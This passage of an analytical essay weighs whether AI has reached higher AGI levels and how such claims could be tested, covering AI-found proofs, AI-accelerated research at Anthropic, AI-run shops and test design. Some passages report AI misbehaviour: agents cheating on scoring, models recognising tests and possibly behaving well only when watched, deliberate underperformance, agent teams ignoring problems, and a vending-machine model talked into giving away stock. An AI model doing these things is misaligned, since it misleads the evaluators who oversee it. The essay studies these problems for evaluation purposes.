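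The Riemann proof has a clearer history. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This is a very good example of aiding invention, because an expert chose the direction and the model took over towards the end. The Aaronson-Ambainis run looks more like independent work, since the system found its proof after days of running.

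These successes are also a selected sample. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem in September, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the company announced a solution to one. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra resolved only two of the 68 open conjectures. Like the best mathematicians, a system can evidently produce a historic proof and still fail at most of the research problems it attempts.

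### Choosing a question worth answering

The proofs easily satisfy the short phrase for level 4 and, at least within mathematics, the fuller description in the press, which requires new innovations. A stricter reader could object that an inventor has to notice that something is worth inventing, and that Riemann and the others who posed these problems had already done that.

Taken literally, this standard is too strict. Andrew Wiles proved a theorem that Fermat had stated more than 350 years earlier, and people still consider his work original. Finding a long proof also involves many smaller choices about which intermediate results to aim for. Lean can check whether a result follows, but not whether it is worth pursuing, so systems that find such proofs must have some ability to choose.

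Choosing a research direction is harder because no final theorem shows whether the choice was right. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tested something closer to this ability. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation takes judgment because the designer has to pick an ability that matters, set tasks that some current systems pass and others fail, and foresee how an agent might cheat.

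Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful, perhaps by being good enough for a researcher to take seriously. On that reading, models have improved noticeably in a year but still don't design evaluations that METR would want to run.

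In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If a model's score depends on how closely it matches human ratings, the test partly measures agreement with the raters, and a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the models than the one on evaluation design, where the people who scored the work were also its potential users.

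Both tasks are narrow, and both come from a single organisation. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short. For now, the evidence supports level 4 for problems that someone has already stated precisely, but not the stricter reading.

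### A level with a number attached

Another way to judge whether AI aids invention is to measure how much it speeds up research. Anthropic has defined a level like this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company will count its progress as "dramatically accelerated" by AI when two conditions hold. First, its models' overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the automation of research explains the change, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. None of OpenAI's five levels has a criterion this specific.

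METR has tried to measure the rate. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details the estimates in the first four rows below.

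| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| An Anthropic indicator from its August risk report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at the estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI adds 0.72 times the earlier rate and other causes add 0.18. AI's contribution alone would bring progress to 1.72 times the earlier rate. The policy requires only that overall progress has doubled and that automation is a plausible explanation, so the 1.72 figure wouldn't rule out Anthropic having crossed the threshold.

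Anthropic has come closer to saying that it meets the threshold. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic's share-sale filing stated that the company "may imminently meet" the criterion. Cotra, who works at METR but had no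 part in the assessment, thinks the company already meets it.

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true number is above or below 2. The practical difference between 1.9 and 2.1 is also small, so Anthropic is probably best described as close to its threshold or slightly past it. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up.

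*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. The drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included is harder to interpret. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

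A more basic difficulty is that the policy refers to overall capabilities, while most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a machine learning test run without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data. A company could double its rate of progress on tasks with clear answers while barely improving at the judgment that METR's evaluation-design task requires.

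### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Doubling a company's rate of progress requires much more than doubling the output of its researchers, and Cotra's argument shows why. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training computation and a set of "compute multipliers", meaning better methods that get more out of the same computation. Suppose multipliers used to contribute growth of m a year and computation contributed k. If computation keeps growing at the same rate and the total doubles, the new contribution from multipliers, m′, must satisfy:

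m′ + k = 2(m + k), so m′/m = 2 + k/m

If k is half of m, researchers have to find multipliers 2.5 times as fast, and if the two are equal, three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some of the growth to have other causes, she gets a range of roughly four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speed-up of about twelve times.

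The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answer depends heavily on how much labour is assumed to contribute relative to experiments. Under Cotra's assumption that they contribute equally, finding multipliers 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour. It would take about three times the labour if labour's share were 80%, and about 21 times if it were 30%. Staff estimates of their own productivity are a weak check on any of these numbers.

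Models could speed up research tenfold and still be unable to do it alone. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's threshold describes what people and models achieve together, so a company can cross it while people still choose most of the research directions. In that respect, the threshold is a quantified version of "aid in invention".

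### A shop and a café with AI managers

There is much less evidence on level 5, and most of it comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses as an experiment. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes the start of one such experiment, a shop called Andon Market. The owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude models, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with the staff rota and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

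The founders were right to be sceptical. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report from the news site SFGate, whose reporter found that the store had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. An earlier AI-run vending machine, for which Andon Labs supplied the technology, went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal journalists talked the model into giving away its entire stock.

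An agent called Mona does little better running a café in Stockholm. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. On many days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. Mona's main problem is a lack of customers, and a human manager's wages would also exceed the takings from ten sales, so the comparison is less unfavourable to AI than it sounds.

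Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive of these businesses, while subordinate agents handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, and people do the physical work. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Hiring someone involves several dependent steps over days or weeks, so this is a real achievement at level 3, regardless of the business's financial results.

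People were involved in the shop's first dismissal, so Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson isn't quite accurate in describing the arrangement as having no human "decision-makers". The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna repeatedly warned the employee and then recommended dismissal, but that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This was a sensible safeguard for the employee, but it also means that the AI didn't make the most consequential decision alone.

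The same case exposed two weaknesses that matter more than the lost money. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the shop's lateness policy, but someone had to remind it of the policy before it acted. This resembles the gap in long-term memory that lowered GPT-5's AGI score by ten points. Luna also struggles to act unless something prompts it. Unlike a chatbot, a manager has to act without being asked, for instance when an employee is late for the tenth time and no customer complains.

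A few small businesses can't show what AI managers are capable of in general. Many new shops with human managers lose money in their first months too, and Andon Labs has no identical human-managed shop for comparison. Having an AI manager might also have drawn curious visitors or put others off. Still, OpenAI's level 5 requires an AI to do the work of an organisation. Even on an undemanding reading, in which a three-person firm would count, the business must function without outside help, and neither of these businesses has shown that it can.

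### Agents that leave the checking to each other

Running an organisation takes more than a capable manager, so level 5 also depends on how well agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, it traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a pattern also seen in people, where each member of a group does less because someone else might do it. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

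Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for everyone to follow. Both remedies are familiar from human organisations, where a task often goes undone if everyone shares responsibility for it. They are also easy to implement, which suggests that some of the weakness lies in how developers set up the teams and not in the models.

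This finding seems to conflict with the mathematical projects, in which dozens or even thousands of agents worked together successfully. Much of the difference is due to Lean, a proof checker that tests every step, so no agent has to be responsible for catching another's mistakes. A consulting report has no such checker, so an error that one agent overlooks can pass through the whole team.

The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem did the work of one very large research team for four days, which falls short of level 5 on any but the loosest reading. Someone could reasonably argue that they did the work of an organisation, because the group was larger than most companies and its result was good enough to make a research institute proud. But the agents worked on a single problem, and OpenAI's mathematicians set their goal and directed them. A real institute also decides what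 to study, recruits people, raises money and recovers when a project fails.

### Do the levels arrive in order?

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while agents at OpenAI still completed only about a third of their longer delegated tasks without help. If level 3 on OpenAI's scale means dependable work over several days, then AI systems reached level 4, invention, before level 3, which is the opposite of the order the numbering suggests.

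A defender of the sequence could reply that this applies different standards to the two levels. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts if one proof works, whereas an employer needs an assistant to succeed nearly every time. Agents' best results include multi-day projects as well as inventions, but if the standard is reliability, they haven't reached either level.

That reply is partly persuasive, but it supports the order of the levels only within a single subject. In mathematics, where proof checkers can catch mistakes, the strongest systems can work for days, solve open problems and coordinate in their thousands. When running a shop, they can hire a barista but may not apply their own lateness policy without a reminder. No single level on OpenAI's scale describes both. DeepMind's grid describes them better because it rates narrow and general systems separately. A system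 that proves what no person could arguably reaches the Superhuman level at that narrow task, but its general rating still depends on how well it does most other things.

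## What tests could show that a system has moved up a level?

Researchers can test a claim that a system has reached a new level if they first settle the tasks, the people to compare it with, the success rate it needs, the help it may have, and the result that would count as failure. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has done this for its scale. A fair test of OpenAI's level 3 would take about 50 unpublished tasks and almost three years of paid human work, which any large AI company could afford. DeepMind's Competent AGI level would cost far more to test, because it requires a comparison with skilled people in every field.

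### Turning "several days" into a test

The fuller description of OpenAI's level 3 requires an agent that can spend several days taking actions for a user. Nothing could refute a claim that a system meets this description, because a supporter can always point to one job that went well.

Testers first need to choose the tasks. If "several days" means human working time, each task should take a person 16 to 40 hours, or two to five working days. The testers could then draw 50 jobs at random from a list of real jobs of that length, such as all those that 20 firms paid outside contractors to do last month. If they picked the jobs by hand, they could favour ones that suit agents, or ones that agents are likely to fail, and the result wouldn't apply to any other work. Even with random selection, a pass covers only the kinds of work on the list, so if all 20 firms make software, an agent that passes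 has shown only that it can do several days of software work.

Professionals who are new to each job then do it with the same instructions and tools as the agent. Their times show whether the job takes 16 to 40 hours, and their results show what acceptable work looks like. A client judges the human and AI versions without knowing which is which.

The required success rate is a matter of judgment, and 80% is a modest choice for paid work. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, METR (2026) points out that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Testers can reflect this by counting "nines of reliability", −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A rate of 80% is 0.7 nines, 90% is one and 99% is two. They should also record how the agent fails, since an agent that hands a job back on the first morning does less harm than one that delivers wrong accounts at the end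 of the week.

The agent may ask the client the questions a contractor could ask, but nobody may repair its work. The developer picks a harness using practice jobs and can't change it afterwards. The testers also need a spending limit, because some systems keep improving as they get more attempts. METR cites AlphaCode, an early DeepMind programming system, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. One natural limit is the cost of hiring the human professional, which would be $2,100 for a 28-hour job at $75 an hour. METR argues that people and agents should both know their budget and how they will be scored, since someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day.

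The budget set for a test can determine whether an agent or a person does better. On most tasks, according to METR, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR therefore suggests measuring an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

### Why 40 successes out of 50 aren't enough

If the agent succeeds at 40 of the 50 jobs, its score is exactly 80%, but another 50 jobs from the same list could easily have produced 36 or 44. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result:

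(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of jobs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 40 successes, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so an agent that fails a third of its jobs could have produced this result.

| Successes out of 50 | 95% interval | Claim of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 54% to 79% | Refuted |
| 35 | 56% to 81% | Undecided |
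| 40 | 67% to 89% | Undecided |
| 45 | 79% to 96% | Undecided |
| 46 | 81% to 97% | Confirmed |

The agent therefore needs 46 successes to put the whole interval above 80%, and 34 or fewer would refute the claim. An agent whose true rate is exactly 80% has about a 2% chance of reaching 46.

Good agents can fail this standard by chance. One that truly succeeds at 90% of such jobs would reach 46 successes out of 50 only 43% of the time, and even a 95% agent would miss the mark about one time in ten. With 200 jobs, the pass mark falls to 86%, or 172 jobs, and the 90% agent would pass about 97% of the time. But if four people do each job and the average job takes 28 hours, 200 jobs require about 11 years of full-time work for one person, compared with almost three years (5,600 hours) for 50 jobs.

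Running the agent several times on the same 50 jobs is cheaper but adds much less information. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent that fails a job once will often fail it again. If the agent attempts each job six times and the correlation between runs of the same job is 0.7, the 300 runs provide only about as much information as 67 independent ones (300 / (1 + 5 × 0.7)). Jobs that closely resemble each other cause a similar problem. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so they provide less evidence than 228 independent tasks would.

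Everyone has to accept the rules before seeing the score, because small changes afterwards can change the verdict. Suppose the agent succeeds at 43 of 50 jobs, which leaves the claim undecided. Its developer then argues that three of the seven failures had unclear instructions, and perhaps they did. Without those three, the result is 43 out of 47, just enough to confirm the claim. Unclear jobs should be removed before the agent tries them, when nobody knows whether removing them will help it.

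### What DeepMind's Competent level would require

DeepMind's level 2 requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Testing for it would take a distribution of skilled adults' results on every task and a rule for how many tasks count as "most".

Suppose there is an agreed list of cognitive tasks, testers draw 200 of them at random, and "most" means at least 90%. The same method as before would require the system to reach the median on 189 of the 200.

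The next problem is that the human panels must be large. A system that beats 55% of skilled adults at every task is slightly better than the median and should pass. But if each task has a panel of 20 skilled adults and the system has to beat at least ten of them, it would fall short on about a quarter of the tasks by chance, and so fail overall. To classify such a system correctly on 95% of tasks, the testers would need about 250 people per task, or 50,000 results in all. If each person did ten tasks in their own field, the testers would have to recruit 5,000 people. They could use smaller panels if they accepted that systems close to the median will often get the wrong rating.

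Morris and colleagues suggest that whether the people a system is compared with may use AI tools should depend on the realistic alternative to the system. A safety test of a self-driving car, for instance, should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. In late 2026, a skilled programmer's normal tools include agents, so a system tested on programming would have to match people who are using something very like it. Without those tools, the system would be compared with a way of working that fewer and fewer programmers use. Publishing results both with and without the tools seems the only honest solution.

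Another proposal is to test whether a system can predict how well it will do, which would be easy to add to existing tests. Before each task, the system gives a probability that it will succeed. If it gives 90% for each of a hundred tasks but succeeds at only 60, its predictions can't be relied on to show when it needs help, however high its overall score.

A system that passes the tests could still fail at something nobody tested. Morris and colleagues accept this because, they argue, once testers have added new tasks for long enough, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. That reasoning is sound only if the people adding tasks are trying to make the system fail, so sceptics should write some of the tasks.

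### What could make the result wrong

A model may have seen the test tasks in training. Testers can remove most of this risk by using jobs done after the model finished training. They should leave out any job that a contractor did with the help of the developer's own agent, because the developer may have a record of the solution. They also need new jobs for each test, since running a model on the developer's computers reveals the tasks to the developer.

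An agent can cheat on the scoring. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that METR found many cases of cheating when it used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. The remedy is to review every run and count cheating as failure. Missing a few cases can change the verdict. If an agent succeeds at 46 of 50 jobs but two of those successes turn out to be cheats, the claim is no longer confirmed.

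Weak elicitation, which means failing to get the best out of a model, causes errors in the other direction, because a bad harness or a tight budget can make a capable model look incapable. METR's note quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates in one evaluation were too high to calculate a time horizon. The simplest protection is to let the developer choose the harness, because the developer has the strongest reason to choose well. METR has also measured time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Elicitation matters less for interpreting a genuine success, which shows that the system can do the job, than for interpreting a failure, which shows only that it couldn't do the job in that set-up.

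Someone may have guessed how long the tasks take people. Most of the tasks behind METR's original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report, so testers have little experience of timing people on jobs of several days. If every estimate were too long by a factor of 2.3, the size of the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the "several days" test would consist of jobs that take 7 to 17 hours, and an agent could pass it without doing three days' work. Testers have to time people on the actual jobs. They should assign those people at random, so that the strongest don't get all the hardest jobs, and report failed attempts.

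Automatic scoring can pass work that nobody would use. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. It found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests. If the same were true of a 50-job test, an agent with 46 automatic passes would have done only about 23 usable jobs, a success rate of 46% instead of 92%. So a client, rather than a program, has to decide whether each job is acceptable, which takes far less time than doing the job.

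Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In November, METR had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This is a serious problem for alignment tests, because a model might behave well only when it detects one. It matters less for claims that a system has reached a higher level, because a model that recognises a capability test has no obvious reason to do worse unless its training has taught it to hide what it can do.

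Hidden ability is hard to rule out from scores alone. METR looked for signs in GPT-5's reasoning that the model was deliberately underperforming, and concluded that this was unlikely. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Using jobs from real clients also helps, because they look less like a test.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

A 50-job test of each new model would be slow, so analysts usually rely on benchmark results that already exist. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines these results into one score, even for models that have never taken the same benchmark. It uses a latent-ability model, which treats ability as a hidden quantity to be estimated from results:

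Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all known results.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the easier one and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On the harder one, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, which puts C one unit above B. C is therefore two units above A, although A and C were not tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts the missing results: A should score about 27% on the harder benchmark and C about 88% on the easier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, explains that this is how the index can work with whatever subset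 of results is available.

The ECI's zero point and unit size are conventions. For example, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian contrast this with time horizons, which tie ability to human time, a quantity outside the test. The ECI has no such anchor, so it can include many more kinds of benchmark, but its scores are harder to interpret. A score of 160 is better than 150, but neither score corresponds to a practical ability such as working for several days.

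The scores are also too imprecise for a sharp threshold. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If a level began at 143, it would be unclear whether either model had reached it.

Researchers could calibrate the index by giving a dozen models the 50-job test and finding the index score above which they pass. A later model's score would then predict whether it could pass. The prediction could still be badly wrong for a model with an unusual mix of strengths, and the conversion from ECI scores to time horizons that Naam used shows how large such errors might be.

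The method can also give very different estimates of the speed of progress, depending on when the faster period is assumed to begin. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports Anthropic's estimates of how much progress had accelerated by the spring of 2026. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If it began with Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos Preview, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4, an acceleration of 4.3 times. The second figure depends heavily on a single strong model at the end of the series.

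### Why the measures disagree

OpenAI has proposed limiting capability by perplexity, which would replace benchmark scores with a measure that needs no tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November and suggested that companies adopt common limits based on these and other measurements. The figures describe each model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning.

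Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 17 months of progress at the index's earlier pace.

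GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a minimum for what a model can do, not a maximum.

He also expects companies to get around such a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. These objections apply to any level defined by one number, since companies have as much reason to distort a measurement to stay below a threshold as to claim they have passed it. Kaplan proposes that companies also track a finished model's overall capability,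 its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This might suggest that AI has entered a new phase, but the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, suggest steady progress, with no such change in early 2026.

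On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, reported in the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work towards an answer. Loss measures only next-token prediction, while benchmark scores depend on both abilities because benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mostly from better use of tokens, and more of it has since come from better prediction, benchmark scores could have risen steadily while loss was flat at first and then fell quickly.

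The explanation fits GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal losses but very different scores. It is still a hypothesis, published in a note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. Researchers could test it by strictly limiting how many tokens each model may use. If the hypothesis is right, the indices should then follow the loss more closely. WeirdML, on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, already limits models to five attempts, but it has too little early data to settle the question.

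Given this disagreement, a sudden change in one measure isn't enough to show that a system has moved up a level. Each measure tracks a different part of capability, but an employer with a week's work to hand over needs to know whether the agent can do that work.

### Trials with people

The short form of OpenAI's level 4 requires AI that can *aid* in invention. To test this, researchers need to know how people do without the AI. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the AI and compare the results.

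Safety researchers already run tests that compare people with and without access to a model. In one described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, and the difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much the model helps. Some developers also specify the dangerous capabilities they are looking for before they test, a practice the AGI scales lack.

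A similar trial could test level 4 by giving scientists 16-to-40-hour research problems. The number of problems needed depends on how much working times vary. Suppose times typically differ by a factor of about 2.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 60 problems done with AI and 60 without. For a twofold speed-up, they would need about 21 of each.

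Companies' own output figures are easier to obtain, but they can exaggerate the effect. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note on METR's list, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than double individual researchers' speed. The gap between eight and two shows how heavily estimates depend on assumptions without a trial. In February, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code as a cheaper alternative to a trial, but this kind of analysis can only put an upper limit on the gain.

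Trials are prone to selection bias, which gets worse as AI improves. Programmers who use agents all day may refuse to spend a week without them, and the people who agree may be those who benefit least. A trial also measures what a person and a system achieve together, so it can't show that the system could have done the work by itself. This makes it a good test of whether a system can "aid in invention" but a poor test of whether it "acts for several days".

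### Audits inside companies

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a model that a company hasn't released unless the company gives them access, and the terms of that access affect what the public learns.

When METR examined Anthropic's rate of progress this autumn, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the removed information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they can't judge it.

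METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic report from February, was more limited. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, got answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. This is better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, though Anthropic still supplied the answers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, announcing that evaluators from several outside organisations will work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They will report incidents and check figures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research done by AI. If they could also choose the 50 jobs and run the agent themselves, an audit could test an unreleased model nearly as well as outsiders can test a public one. The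 pass mark and the result would have to be exempt from redaction, since neither would help a competitor build anything.

### Ten tasks that two opponents agreed on

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews proposed tests of AGI going back to Alan Turing's imitation game and notes that none is generally accepted. People who disagree about AI can still agree on a test. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They wrote in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" part of AGI.

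| Who could do it | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters |
| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts |
| | Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
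| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar |
| | Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize |
| | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

The rules settle several matters that the published scales leave open. They allow some tailoring, but not a separate system for each of the ten tasks. This restriction matters because companies often present the achievements of several models together. AGI Society makes the same point about the Navier-Stokes proof, which came from an unreleased OpenAI model and so isn't evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can discover. Marcus and Brundage also suggest limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.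 Judges whom both men accept will decide, and may take months.

The mathematical task shows how much such details matter. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, it was narrowed to proofs whose background a computer library already covers, or can cover with limited extra reading. The AI has to convert 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right. This standard is demanding, because a system that succeeds with 97% of papers would get all 20 right only about 54% of the time. But a score of 20 out of 20 gives a 95% Wilson interval for the success rate that starts at 84%, so a pass would be good evidence of reliability.

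This year's two giant formalisations are relevant to this task, which has a limit of ten person-weeks, or about 50 working days. One Anthropic researcher supervised the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is well within the limit, at least if the earlier work on the platform doesn't count. Axiom's project credits 31 people over 24 days, so it probably exceeded the limit. Neither project attempted 20 papers from different areas.

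The bet is harder than its list first suggests because it requires eight of the ten tasks. A system that did all six tasks for ordinary adults and experts would still need two of the last four. Even if it managed the mathematical proofs, it would also have to produce a prizeworthy book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly any human could do. A system could therefore lose the bet and still be more capable than almost everyone at everything else on the list. "Pulitzer-caliber" is also a matter of taste, so a close result might depend on the choice of judges.

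The ten tasks aren't a random sample, so eight successes wouldn't support a statistical claim about cognitive tasks in general. None of them requires a system to do a job for weeks and learn from its mistakes, which AI managers of shops and cafés have struggled to do. The bet's strength is that a sceptic and an optimist agreed on the tasks and the pass mark three years before the deadline. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. On purely financial grounds, those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

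## Has AGI arrived, and who disputes it?

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, and the executives who announced it in September 2026 didn't give one. If general intelligence means competence across as many subjects as an educated person knows, today's strongest models probably have it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most paid work better than people. Nobody has shown that a model meets that definition, and OpenAI's records of its own agents suggest that none does yet.

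### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

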